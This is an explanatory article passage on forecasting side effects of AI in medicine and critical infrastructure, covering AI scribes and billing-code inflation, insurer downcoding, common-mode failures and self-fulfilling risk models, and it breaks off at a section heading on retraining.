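# Predicting the side effects of AI in medicine and critical infrastructure

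## What downstream effects are and what it means to predict them

Hospitals, power companies and water utilities buy artificial intelligence (AI) systems for particular tasks, but some of the effects appear in other departments, organisations or industries. The study of such effects draws on sociology, safety engineering, health economics and research on forecasting. For example, an American hospital buys an AI note-taker, a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, because its doctors spend too much time typing. The drafts contain more detail than the doctors' own notes did. Payment for a visit depends on a complexity code, which is based on the note, so more detail supports higher codes and larger bills. Some insurers respond by cutting what they pay for complex visits or raising premiums.

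*Administrative AI* (2026), which the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) wrote after a meeting of hospital, insurance and government leaders, traces this chain from the clinical note to the insurance premium. Emerson's *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war* (2026) describes a study by Blue Cross Blue Shield, a federation of US health insurers, which estimated that AI-assisted coding added $942 million in costs through 2025.

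A *direct effect* comes from the task itself. For the note-taker, this is a drafted note and some minutes of typing saved. A *downstream effect* arises through the reactions of other people, organisations or systems. The higher code is downstream because somebody in the billing office, or another program, has to act on the note. The insurer's pay cut is further downstream, and the premium further still. A *side effect* is a downstream effect that was not the purpose of putting the tool into use. Side effects can be good. For example, PHTI raises the possibility that fuller notes will direct money towards the patients who need the most care, even though the tool was bought to reduce typing.

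Whether something counts as a side effect therefore depends on why the buyer bought the tool, and buyers often have more than one reason. PHTI cites a report on customers of Suki, which sells note-takers, in which one health system's revenue rose by an average of $1,004 per clinician per month. If a hospital signed its contract because of that figure, its higher bills were an intended effect. The rise in premiums was still a side effect, since no hospital buys a note-taker to make its patients' insurance more expensive.

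An *unanticipated effect* is one that the people who decided on the deployment did not foresee. Many unintended effects are foreseen. Chen, Beam and colleagues (2022) wrote of "unintended (but predictable) consequences" of medical AI in *Potential Trade-Offs and Unintended Consequences of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in a National Academy of Medicine book. The political scientist Frank de Zwart argued in a 2015 article, *Unintended but not unanticipated consequences*, that social scientists had let the word "unintended" replace "unanticipated" and so lost sight of a common case, in which an official foresees a bad effect and accepts it. A better forecast helps a manager who did not foresee the effect, but it does little about one who foresaw it and approved the deployment anyway because the harm would fall on someone else.

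### What AI does in these sectors in 2026

The best figures on AI use in hospitals come from researchers at the US government's health-technology office and two universities. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed survey answers from 2,203 hospitals, collected between April and October 2025. After weighting the answers to represent the whole country, they found that 81% of hospitals used AI. Note-taking was the most common use, at 73%. About 70% used programs that predict how an inpatient's health will develop. These programs calculate a risk score from the test results and vital signs in the patient's electronic record, and alert a nurse or doctor when the score passes a threshold. They are often used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. AI helped to interpret medical images at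 55% of hospitals, for instance by marking a suspicious area on a scan.

Much of the rest is office work. AI helped with scheduling at 53% of hospitals and with billing at 53%, and at 45% it suggested billing codes from the patient's chart. It recommended treatments at 41%. Hospitals that used any AI reported, on average, about nine of the sixteen uses on the questionnaire, so one tool's output can easily become another's input. For example, a note that one tool drafts may go to a second tool for coding. These are percentages of hospitals, not doctors, so a hospital that uses the note-taker in a few clinics can give the same answer as one that uses it in every consulting room.

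*Critical infrastructure* means the services whose loss would quickly endanger life or the economy, such as electricity, water, transport, communications and health care. Outside health care, AI has four main uses. It forecasts demand. Grid operators have to match generation to consumption from moment to moment, so they estimate tomorrow's load from the weather, the calendar and past use, and schedule power stations to meet it. AI also guides maintenance by using sensor readings to identify the pump or transformer that looks likely to fail next. It detects problems such as leaks, short circuits and intrusions into computer networks. In some places it also controls equipment directly, adjusting a pump or a battery within limits that engineers have set.

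*Load-Bearing*, a study by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes AI as becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. The three authors say AI also depends on infrastructure, because it needs data centres, which need electricity, water and telecommunications. They note that the stakes differ between sectors. A faulty model at a bank may send a customer a needless fraud alert, while a faulty control system at a utility may leave a town without power or water.

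Adoption figures as good as those for hospitals are hard to find for power, water and transport. Counting purchases would also miss staff who use public chatbots for troubleshooting, writing code or analysing incidents without telling anyone. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure from the Australian research agency CSIRO, calls this shadow AI. Nobody can forecast its side effects if the organisation does not know it is happening.

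### Merton's account of unanticipated consequences

In 1936 the American sociologist Robert K. Merton asked why deliberate action so often has results that the people acting did not expect, and gave five reasons. His paper, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, is the usual starting point for the subject, although later writers tend to replace the word "unanticipated". In *Unintended Consequences of Nationwide Electronic Health Record Adoption*, Colicchio, Cimino and Del Fiol (2019) credit Merton with coining "unintended consequences" and use the phrase for the harmful results of human endeavour. Merton, however, warned readers not to assume that an unforeseen result is a bad one.

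Ignorance is the most obvious reason people fail to foresee side effects. People act before they know everything relevant, and Merton pointed out that this is often sensible, since finding out takes time and effort that they need for other things. Chen and colleagues retell the case of a research team that built a model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that a hospital could treat those at high risk and send the others home. The model gave patients who also had asthma a *lower* risk of death because hospital policy was to send them straight to intensive care, where more aggressive treatment improved their chances. The team noticed the pattern and traced its cause, but a hospital that installed the model without knowing about the policy might have given less care to some of its sickest patients.

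Error is a separate problem, in which people have information but reason badly from it. Merton singled out the habit of assuming that whatever worked before will work again. Early studies of electronic health records in the United States were mostly favourable, and after a 2009 law the federal government paid hospitals to adopt them. Adoption rose eightfold in six years. Colicchio and colleagues argue that the early studies were weak, many of them short before-and-after comparisons, and that the gains in cost and quality expected from nationwide use had not materialised after four years. There was evidence, but it could not support a conclusion about thousands of hospitals running commercial systems.

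Merton's third reason is the "imperious immediacy of interest", which means that someone wants the immediate result so much that they do not consider the later ones. Pendleton and colleagues recall that utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. The immediate benefit was that engineers could read distant instruments without driving out to them. Ignorance surely played a part too, since few people in 1995 can have clearly pictured an attack on a water plant through the internet. Merton's categories overlap like this in most real cases.

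Basic values can have the same effect, because people who feel that duty requires an action do not stop to calculate what will follow from it. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic, in which religious devotion to work and thrift produced wealth, which then wore away the thrift. Medical billing is a more modest example. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the American Hospital Association (AHA) rejects the claim that AI tools inflate bills and appeals to hospitals' "legal, ethical and contractual obligations" to code appropriately. A doctor who takes that duty seriously has no reason to ask how complete notes at every hospital in the country will affect total spending. PHTI expects spending to rise even if every code is correct.

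Finally, a public prediction can change how people act, which can make it more or less accurate. Merton's example was Karl Marx's forecast of deepening misery among workers, which encouraged them to organise and so became less accurate. Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable* (2026) reported a June 2026 projection by the consultancy PwC that medical costs for US employers' health plans would rise 9% the next year, with AI documentation tools among the largest drivers. An insurer that believes this may raise its premiums at once, so that premiums go up even if the extra billing never arrives. Or it may cut its payments for complex visits, which would shrink the extra cost and make the projection look wrong.

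Of the five, better information directly reduces only ignorance and error. A person in a hurry, or with a strong sense of duty, may have the relevant forecast and not read it.

Merton also raised two problems of method that remain. The first is attributing an outcome to its cause. AHA holds that bills have risen because patients are sicker, and cites a rise of about 5% in a standard measure of how ill hospital patients are between 2019 and 2024, a period that was mostly over before AI note-takers became common. To separate that trend from the effect of the tools, a researcher needs to compare hospitals that bought them with similar hospitals that did not. The second problem is working out what people originally intended, because they revise their reasons afterwards, as in Merton's example of a rider who is thrown from a horse and says he was simply dismounting.

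### Cascades and common-mode failures

Some side effects are breakdowns that affect many places, and these can happen in two ways. In a *cascade*, the failure of one part causes others to fail. In a *common-mode failure*, several parts fail together because they share a component or a weakness, rather than because one failure causes another.

If a hospital's laboratory computer stops sending out results, emergency doctors cannot decide whom to admit and whom to send home, so the beds fill up. Ambulances divert to the next hospital, whose emergency department was already busy and soon fills up too. This kind of spreading failure is called a cascade, and it happens faster in a power grid. When a transmission line disconnects, its current shifts at once to the remaining lines. If one of those was near its limit, protective equipment switches it off, and the lines still in service have to carry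 even more. Thapa and colleagues imagine a cascade that begins when an AI assistant gives a grid operator plausible but unsafe switching advice. The operator, who is tired, follows it, and the strain passes to neighbouring systems.

The note-takers could cause a common-mode failure in hospitals. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026), a study from Emory University, covers the 2,784 hospitals that use electronic records from Epic, the largest supplier in the country. By June 2025, 1,744 of them, or 62.6%, belonged to health systems that had installed a note-taker or were installing one. Three products accounted for more than 80% of the installations. If the maker of the most popular one released an update that sometimes dropped the word "not" from a sentence, hundreds of hospitals could have the same kind of error in their records on the same morning, without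 the error spreading from one hospital to another.

On the grid, the shared part might be a demand forecast. Several neighbouring operators buy their forecasts from one supplier, whose model was trained only on data from milder summers. On a record-breaking hot evening the forecasts are all too low, and each operator schedules too little generation. An operator that runs short can normally import power from its neighbours, but that evening they are short too.

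A backup offers less protection when it shares parts with the system it backs up. Suppose two systems are each down one day in a hundred. If their failures are independent, both are down on the same day only once in 10,000 days. Now suppose each is still down one day in a hundred, but half of its failures come from a component they share. Both are then down about one day in 200, which is fifty times as often.

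The two patterns also call for different precautions. Spare capacity, or a switch that isolates the damaged part, can stop a cascade from spreading. Neither helps much against a flaw that is already present everywhere; for that, an organisation needs a backup built from different parts. Thapa and colleagues include shared software and common models among the routes of what they call "cross-system cascade risk". That broad category may be convenient for a security review, but an engineer choosing a backup should distinguish the two patterns. A single event can involve both, as when a shared flaw disables several control rooms and each one sets off its own cascade.

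### Three grades of prediction

People use "predicting a side effect" to describe quite different achievements. The first grade of prediction is naming the effect, usually along with its mechanism, for example that fuller notes will lead to higher bills. The second is estimating its probability and size, such as a 70% chance that the tools will add more than 1% to insurers' spending on office visits. The third is saying when and where it will occur, such as in specific hospitals in the first year after installation.

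Naming an effect is much easier than predicting its size or timing, and it is easy to overrate. A long enough list of possible harms will contain some that happen, so judging the person who wrote it requires counting the harms that never happened, which almost nobody does. Naming an effect still helps a hospital decide what to measure, but the hospital also needs to know the effect's size to decide whether the tool is worth buying, and its timing to decide when to have extra staff on duty.

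One warning about cloud computing, the renting of storage and processing from large data centres, did well at the first grade but went no further. Pendleton and colleagues, who wrote *Load-Bearing*, published a paper in January 2024 on the risks of concentrating the information and systems of daily life in a handful of huge cloud companies. Several large outages followed, and in December 2026 they wrote that these "have demonstrated the risks we foresaw". They have a fair claim to have foreseen this kind of failure, but not how likely an outage was, how much it would cost, or which company would go down in which month. A hospital that knew only the kind of failure would have had good reason to keep paper forms, but could not have worked out how many days' supply to print.

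Forecasts with numbers and dates are rarer and easier to prove wrong. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 31.5% of hospitals used generative AI in 2024 and another 24.7% planned to within a year. It concluded that about half of hospitals would use it by the end of 2025. Use did rise, but the size of the forecast's error depends on which tools are counted. The next survey, which closed before the forecast was published, found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI. For tools integrated with the hospital's electronic records, which the earlier study's title specifies, the figure was 61%, only about five percentage points above the combined share of existing users and hospitals with plans. A forecast can be scored fairly at the second grade only if the definition is fixed beforehand.

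That forecast was about adoption, which can be checked with a questionnaire. Forecasts of side effects are harder to check, even afterwards. Before the $942 million figure appeared, BCBSA, the association of the Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers, had suggested that about $2.3 billion of hospital spending might be tied to AI-enabled coding. The two estimates may not cover the same claims or the same period. DHInsights, a digital-health publication, noted that the $2.3 billion study does not identify which AI tools the hospitals used, if any. The AHA considers the accusation unsubstantiated. Anyone who warned years ago that AI note-takers would raise bills can cite the insurers' figures, but the size of the effect is still disputed.

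## How doctors, hospitals and insurers respond to a new tool

When a tool makes a task cheaper, people do more of it wherever that is profitable. This is probably the simplest way for a side effect to arise, and it can happen even when the tool works perfectly. To trace the effect, a forecaster has to ask which task the tool makes cheaper, who earns more by doing more of it, who pays for the extra work, and what the payer can do to counter the increase.

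American insurers require doctors to get approval, called prior authorization, before giving many expensive scans and drugs. PHTI cites estimates that each round of a request costs the doctor's side $20 to $30 and the insurer $40 to $50. These costs gave both sides a reason not to prolong an argument. Now doctors' offices use AI to draft requests and appeals, and insurers use it to sort and evaluate them. Participants at PHTI's workshop described "bot wars", and one provider complained that "bots don't get tired of asking questions". If software halves the cost of a round but the two sides go three rounds instead of one, the total cost rises by half. PHTI has not yet found evidence that the average cost per claim falls once the price of the software is included.

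Most American insurers pay a *fee for service*, a separate payment for each visit, test or operation. *The barriers to realizing AI's promise in health care* (Owens, 2026) describes an October 2026 report in which PHTI argues that the AI uses that suit this system have spread fastest. Most of them are office tools, which PHTI's director, Caroline Pearson, said "can make money for the entities that adopt them". Tools that treat patients are harder to get paid for. PHTI concludes that AI will probably make American care more expensive and wasteful unless government and industry act together.

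### How a fuller note becomes a larger bill

AI note-takers, which the industry calls *ambient scribes*, draft the doctor's notes. GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a briefing from the US Congress's audit office, explains that once the doctor has checked the draft, a medical coder turns it into standard codes for the diagnoses and services, often with suggestions from another AI tool. The codes go to the insurer as a claim.

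For an ordinary visit by an existing patient, the code has five levels. Since 2021 the level has depended on how difficult the doctor's decisions were or how long the visit took. Suppose a man with high blood pressure comes in about a sore knee. The doctor examines the knee and raises the dose of the man's blood pressure tablets but, running late, types only two lines about the knee. That note supports level 3. A scribe's draft includes the dose change and supports level 4, which pays $33 more at this clinic. The higher code is right because the doctor did the work. It would be wrong if the doctor had only remarked that the man's blood pressure looked fine and the draft had listed it as a condition treated that day, but the insurer would receive the same code.

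For hospital stays, insurers mostly pay a fixed price for each *diagnosis-related group*, a class of similar admissions. Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* explains that a secondary diagnosis, such as kidney disease in a patient admitted for a stroke, can move the stay into a higher-paying group. *Coding intensity* is the amount of illness and work that the codes show for a given group of patients. *Upcoding* means using codes that overstate the illness or work.

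Hospitals at first wanted AI scribes mainly to ease their doctors' workload. The health-news outlet STAT (2026) reports that one hospital's chief medical information officer, who called the scribes "magic" in 2023, now also wants "coding uplift", meaning higher payment per visit.

Price is one reason for the change. In NIHCM's *Hannah Neprash on Ambient AI Scribes*, the University of Minnesota health-policy researcher puts the cost at $300 to $500 per user per month, or $3,600 to $6,000 a year. Competition is another reason. *Ambient AI scribes and the coding arms race* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025) points out that Doximity, an online network for doctors, now offers a free scribe, so other sellers have to compete on what their products do after the transcript is made. In July 2025 one of them, Ambience, was already advertising that its product "drives revenue-cycle performance".

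Estimates of the extra revenue differ widely. In Suki's figures, the health system gained $1,004 per clinician per month, or about $12,000 a year, and billed 5% more visits at level 5 and 7% more at level 4. Those figures come from a document that helps to sell the product. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), compared doctors in one health system who adopted a scribe with colleagues who did not. Advisory Board (2026), a health-care consultancy, puts the gain in that study at roughly $3,000 a year, some of which may come from seeing more patients rather than from higher codes. That gain would not cover even the cheapest subscription in Neprash's range, which gives a finance director a reason to look for more revenue.

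### How insurers respond

An insurer that receives higher billing codes can pay them, move expensive visits down a level (*downcoding*), or cut its rates. Insurers have programs that find doctors whose codes look high compared with their peers' and automatically reduce the payment. Digital Health Insights' *Ambient AI scribes are boosting provider revenue* (2026) reports that Cigna, a large insurer, began downcoding on October 1, 2025. Doctors protested, and PHTI reports that several insurers have paused, delayed or withdrawn such policies. Legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills to restrict downcoding by AI.

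Cutting rates for everyone also takes income from clinics that haven't bought an AI scribe. Suppose two clinics each see 1,000 patients and bill half the visits at level 4. One buys a scribe, and its level 4 visits rise from 500 to 600. At an extra $33 each, that costs the insurer $3,300. To recover this, the insurer cuts its price for all 1,100 level 4 visits by $3. The clinic with the scribe still takes in $1,500 more than before, while the other loses $1,500. If the second clinic then buys a scribe with the same effect, and the insurer cuts rates again, both clinics end up with their original income minus the price of a subscription.

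PHTI warns in particular about financial losses at clinics without AI scribes, since these clinics tend to be small, rural or independent. Clinics could keep adopting scribes even if the tools stopped bringing in extra money overall, because any clinic without one would be at a financial disadvantage.

Higher billing codes can cost patients money before premiums rise, because someone who owes 20% of each bill pays more as soon as the code goes up. *Health plans say AI is pushing healthcare costs higher* (Olsen, 2026) reports a PwC survey in which nearly 70% of health plans ranked AI documentation and coding among the top three causes of rising costs.

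Some insurers gain when doctors record more diagnoses. In Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers to cover older Americans and pays more for sicker members. The American Hospital Association cites a finding by Medicare's advisory commission that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to these plans. Neprash notes that some scribes are sold partly on their ability to maximise the diagnoses that raise such payments. Paying a fixed sum per patient therefore does not solve the problem if the sum depends on recorded illness, because the incentive moves from billing for higher-level visits to recording more diagnoses.

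### What the claims data show

Trilliant Health, a health-care analytics company, examined insurance claims from six large health systems that had publicly announced they were using AI scribes. In *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination*, the company reports that the share of visits billed at levels 4 and 5 rose in all six between 2018 and 2024. The share rose by about 7 to 12 percentage points for existing patients and by about 12 to 20 points for new patients, for whom one system went from 60.5% to 80%.

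These changes are large, but they are weak evidence about scribes. Trilliant had no comparison group, and most of the period came before scribes were common. The rules for choosing a level also changed in 2021. An earlier Trilliant study, which did not select for AI use, found that the share of level 4 visits in physicians' offices grew from 38.5% to 45% between 2018 and 2023. Much of the rise in the six systems would probably have happened without scribes.

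BCBSA, whose members pay the bills it studies, has looked at hospital stays as well as clinics. Its first study, in March 2026, used tens of thousands of maternity admissions up to March 2025. According to Becker's *Hospital AI billing tools may be driving up healthcare costs by billions*, diagnoses of anaemia from blood loss surged at some hospitals without a matching rise in treatment. BCBSA put the cost of that one diagnosis at $22 million in a year.

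The $942 million estimate followed in September. Wilkins (2026), in *AI Battle Between Insurers and Hospitals Jacked Up Patient Prices*, reports that the share of hospital stays billed as medically complex rose from 37% at the start of 2023 to 40% at the end of 2025. Secondary diagnoses accounted for $653 million of the cost. Anaemia was again the example, with diagnoses after bowel surgery rising faster than transfusions.

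The $942 million is the cost of the rise in complex coding, and the claim that AI caused that rise is a further inference. The figure also doesn't isolate the effect of AI scribes, because software that searches hospital charts for billable diagnoses could produce the same pattern. In *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (Muoio, 2026), BCBSA's Razia Hashmi conceded "an element of correct coding" but thought upcoding was more likely.

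PHTI is a nonprofit that neither sends nor pays these bills, so its October report is the least influenced by financial interest of the three. But the billing figures that Pennic (2026) quotes from it in *PHTI Releases Landmark Framework to Scale High-Value Clinical AI Over Administrative Waste* are the ones from Suki's customer. Sellers have reason to publicise a large number to win customers, and insurers have reason to do so to justify cuts.

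### Sicker patients, better notes or inflated codes

The American Hospital Association says hospital patients are sicker for several reasons, including an ageing population and the move of routine care out of hospitals. That move can raise the share of complex cases even if no patient becomes sicker and coding doesn't change. If a hospital has 100 inpatients, 37 of them complex, and sends eight of the simple cases to a day clinic, its complex share rises from 37% to 40%. But the move would not explain more anaemia without more transfusions.

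In *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026), billing companies answer that their tools correct years of under-documentation. Trilliant finds this plausible, and suggests that doctors used to choose low codes because their notes were incomplete or because they feared prosecution for overbilling. It considers fraud unlikely, since that would take a conspiracy among unrelated health systems or their suppliers. This is a good argument against deliberate fraud, but it does little to rule out inflated codes, because hospitals that buy similar products for the same financial reason can all drift towards higher codes without conspiring.

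The anaemia figures could reflect either more complete recording or incorrect codes. A mild case may be real and need no transfusion, and a hospital that used to ignore mild cases may now record them. Bot Mutiny's *BCBSA: Hospital AI Coding Added $942M in Costs* (2026) quotes BCBSA as writing that such diagnoses "may be derived from single laboratory values", so checking those values can help distinguish the two explanations. If patients with the same blood results went uncoded in 2022, recording has changed. If the results do not meet the definition of anaemia, the codes are wrong.

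More generally, three kinds of data would help to separate the explanations:

| What researchers would check | If patients are sicker | If older notes left things out | If new codes overstate illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding at similar hospitals without the tools | Rises too | Stays flat | Stays flat |
| Test results of patients with a given code | Unchanged | Unchanged or milder | Milder, some below the definition |
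| Independent coders who hear the visit | Agree with the new codes, and with the old ones | Agree with the new codes, but raise those from unaided notes | Lower the new codes |

McDill (2026) describes a University of Minnesota study, led by Neprash and Paige Nong, that uses national Medicare claims to compare clinicians before and after their health systems adopted AI scribes. The researchers planned to finish in December 2026. They intend to separate spending that comes from extra visits from spending that comes from higher codes, which would be an advance. But claims do not include the conversation between clinician and patient, so the researchers cannot use them to check whether a code was accurate. Trilliant says scribes create a digital record that an auditor could check. GAO is less hopeful, because some products do not keep the recording or the transcript.

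### What doctors gain

The evidence for benefits to doctors is stronger than the evidence for the billing effect, but it is still uneven. *Beyond Time Saved*, a paper on how to evaluate scribes, cites a review that pooled 14 studies, generally of low quality, and found a moderate fall in documentation workload. *Beyond human ears* summarises a study of 45 clinicians that found a median saving of 2.6 minutes per appointment and 29.3% less after-hours work on records. Trilliant cites a survey of 263 providers in which burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days.

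PHTI's figure is much smaller, about two hours per physician per *year*. Light use probably explains part of the gap. In one large rollout, more than 7,000 physicians used scribes for 2.5 million visits over 14 months. That is roughly 350 visits each, which a busy family doctor would see in a few weeks.

AI scribes sometimes produce shorter notes. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, a study of 100 clinicians, scribes cut documentation time during the shift by 73 seconds per patient, and notes were about 690 characters shorter after adjustment. A shorter note can still contain more billable facts, so length alone is a bad way to monitor scribes' effect on billing.

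The gains can be compared with the costs only roughly. *Beyond Time Saved* puts the cost of physician burnout, in turnover and reduced hours, at $4.6 billion a year. If every doctor had a scribe, and the fall in burnout in that 30-day survey were real, lasting and reflected in those costs, the saving would be about $1.2 billion a year. On the cost side, BCBSA's estimate is $942 million between 2023 and 2025, for its own members only. The two figures are of comparable size, so scribes are not obviously a bad bargain for the country. They are not equivalent, though, because a doctor who quits is a loss to everyone, whereas a higher bill mostly moves money from patients and employers to hospitals. Only the labour and software that hospitals and insurers buy to contest each other's claims are simply wasted.

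### Who predicted higher bills, and when

This mechanism was known long before scribes. In September 2012, as hospitals were installing electronic records, the US health secretary and attorney general wrote to hospital associations about "troubling indications" that some providers were using the software to game the payment system. But in 2014 Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha compared hospitals that had adopted electronic records with similar hospitals that had not, and found no evidence that adopters were increasing their Medicare payments. A forecaster who had read the letter and the study would have known to watch for this problem with scribes, but would have had little idea how large it would be.

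Warnings specifically about scribes came late. *Why AI is good for our health but may hurt our wallets* (2024) covered medical AI and health spending in general. PHTI's *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (March 2025) described the financial impact as unclear in its summary of findings. Four months later, Ambience was advertising revenue gains. Dai and colleagues published their warning of a coding arms race on December 24, 2025, and Nong and Neprash followed in January 2026 with a *JAMA Health Forum* article on the unintended consequences of using scribes for billing. Holmgren and colleagues' revenue data also appeared that month, and the Trilliant and BCBSA studies came out in March.

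The specific warnings came weeks before the first published evidence, but after sellers had begun to promote the effect. Neprash said the horse was "already out of the barn". The warnings belong to the first grade of prediction because they included no probability or size. Neprash also named some consequences that nobody has yet measured properly, such as a free check-up becoming a billable problem visit because the scribe recorded a complaint.

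Later forecasts were more confident about direction than about size. In April 2026 Pearson told Axios that she expected a "hockey stick" increase in coding once good data for 2025 arrived. BCBSA's hospital figures now run to the end of 2025, but a rise from 37% to 40% between two endpoints doesn't show whether growth accelerated, and the figures leave out clinics, where much of the use of scribes takes place. Mehmet Oz, who runs Medicare, predicted in September that AI would "turbocharge" billing and raise costs at first, then save money in the long term (Hughes, 2026, *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*). He gave no size for the increase or date for the savings, so almost any path of spending over the next decade would be consistent with his forecast.

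## Predictions that change the outcomes they predict

The pneumonia model predicted a low risk of death for asthma patients because its data reflected the hospital's existing treatment policy. When a hospital starts using a risk model, the model's scores also influence outcomes. Doctors act on the scores, their actions change who gets ill and who dies, and the hospital later uses records of those outcomes to judge and retrain the model. This requires no financial motive and happens even when doctors use the model exactly as its makers intended.

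A prediction can make an outcome more or less likely, depending on how doctors respond to it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) compares a model that predicts hospital readmission with one that predicts death. The readmission prediction can be *self-defeating*, because staff arrange extra follow-up care for flagged patients, and some of them then stay well at home. The death prediction can be *self-fulfilling*, because doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment from a patient with a high predicted risk, who then dies.

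### What AUC and calibration measure

Researchers usually judge a risk model by its discrimination and its calibration. *Discrimination* is how well the model ranks patients who go on to have the event above those who do not. The standard measure is the *AUC* ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who had the event a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *Calibration* is how closely the predicted risks match how often the event occurs. For example, about 30% of the patients with a predicted risk of 30% should have the event.

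A model can have a high AUC and poor calibration, or the reverse. Halving every score doesn't change the AUC, because the patients stay in the same order, but it makes the percentages wrong. If a model gives every patient the hospital's average risk, its predictions are well calibrated but useless for ranking patients.

Ordinary machine learning assumes that the outcomes come from a process that the model does not affect. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues dropped that assumption and called the result *performative prediction*. Their central quantity is the *performative risk*:

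PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

θ stands for the model's settings, z for one patient's data and outcome, and ℓ for the size of the model's error on that patient. D(θ) is the set of patients and outcomes that arises once the model is in use. In ordinary training D is fixed, so a model can reduce its error only by predicting better. When D depends on θ, a model can also reduce its error by making outcomes easier to predict.

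A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so that retraining gives the same model back. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. Neither definition requires that patients do well. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) adds that the original framework omits the case where the hospital leaves the model switched off, so the framework cannot be used to describe the effect of switching the model on.

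### A harmful model that appears accurate

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows when a model can hurt patients and still pass the usual checks. In the paper, a model is *harmful* if some group of patients does worse under the treatment rule based on it than under the old rule, and *self-fulfilling* if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment.

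One example is a cancer centre that wants to give fewer dying patients radiotherapy because of its side effects. It treats only the patients whom a model expects to live longest, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds the treatment from the patients it would help.

Suppose there are 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones, and the centre at first treats them all. Six months later 60 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group are alive. A model trained on these records gives the two groups survival chances of 60% and 40%. To find its AUC, pair each of the 100 survivors with each of the 100 patients who died, which makes 10,000 pairs:

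- In 60 × 60 = 3,600 pairs the survivor had a slow tumour and the other patient a fast one, so the model ranked them correctly.
- In (60 × 40) + (40 × 60) = 4,800 pairs both had the same kind of tumour, so the scores tie and the pairs count as 2,400.
- The AUC is (3,600 + 2,400) ÷ 10,000 = 0.60.

The centre now treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 50%. Nothing changes for the slow group, but survival in the fast group falls to 20%. There are 80 survivors and 120 deaths, which makes 9,600 pairs:

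- The ranking is correct in 60 × 80 = 4,800 pairs.
- The scores tie in (60 × 40) + (20 × 80) = 4,000 pairs, which count as 2,000.
- The AUC is (4,800 + 2,000) ÷ 9,600, or about 0.71.

Twenty more patients have died, and the model ranks patients better than before because the gap between the groups has widened.

Checking calibration would show that something had changed, since the model predicted 40% survival in the fast group and only 20% survived. It would not show whether the model had overestimated survival or the new policy had caused deaths. If the centre retrains the model, the new model predicts 20%, which matches the data, and the centre continues to withhold treatment. The new model is performatively stable. Its average squared error is 0.20, compared with 0.24 when the centre treated everyone, because an outcome that happens to 20% of a group is easier to predict than one that happens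 to 40%.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results for a deliberately simple setting. The treatment, the outcome and the patient feature each have two values. Before the model arrives, doctors treat everyone or no one; afterwards they treat only the group whose predicted value is above a threshold. The mix of patients stays the same. Only one group's treatment changes, so any change in the AUC comes from that group, and it shows whether the group did better or worse:

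| Whom doctors treat under the model | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The cancer centre's case is in the first row of the table. In simulations of this setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that some harmful models' AUC rose by more than 0.1, and this did not require extreme treatment effects. They intend the table to help people work out afterwards whether a poorly tested model did harm, and do not recommend it as a substitute for testing.

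They also show that a model that is well calibrated both on the old records and after deployment has not changed patients' outcomes, at least in this setting. The model's prediction for a given group is a fixed number, so if it matched the group's outcomes both times, those outcomes stayed the same. Either doctors treat the group as they did before, or the change in treatment makes no difference. The proofs do not cover real practice, where doctors already treat some patients in each group and weigh dozens of features. But medicines and device regulators in the United States and Europe ask mainly for monitoring of predictive performance, and the simple case is enough to show that such monitoring can fail to detect a policy that kills patients.

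### A useful alarm that appears to fail

In the last row of the table, a falling AUC is a good sign because it results from successful treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that warns when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond with fluids and a steroid, and if these work, the blood pressure never drops. When the hospital later checks the program, it finds a warning with no event after it, just as it would for a false alarm.

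Suppose a ward has 100 patients with a 10% risk of a dangerous episode and 100 with a 40% risk, and an alarm sounds for anyone above 30%. Early treatment cuts the higher risk to 20%, which prevents 20 episodes. But now only 20 of the 100 alarms come before an episode, instead of 40, and the AUC falls from 0.70 to about 0.60. A manager who looks only at accuracy might withdraw the alarm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that a similar effect may explain some of the disappointing accuracy that outside researchers measured for the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used American alarm, although the model may also simply have worked less well in new hospitals.

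### What retraining does

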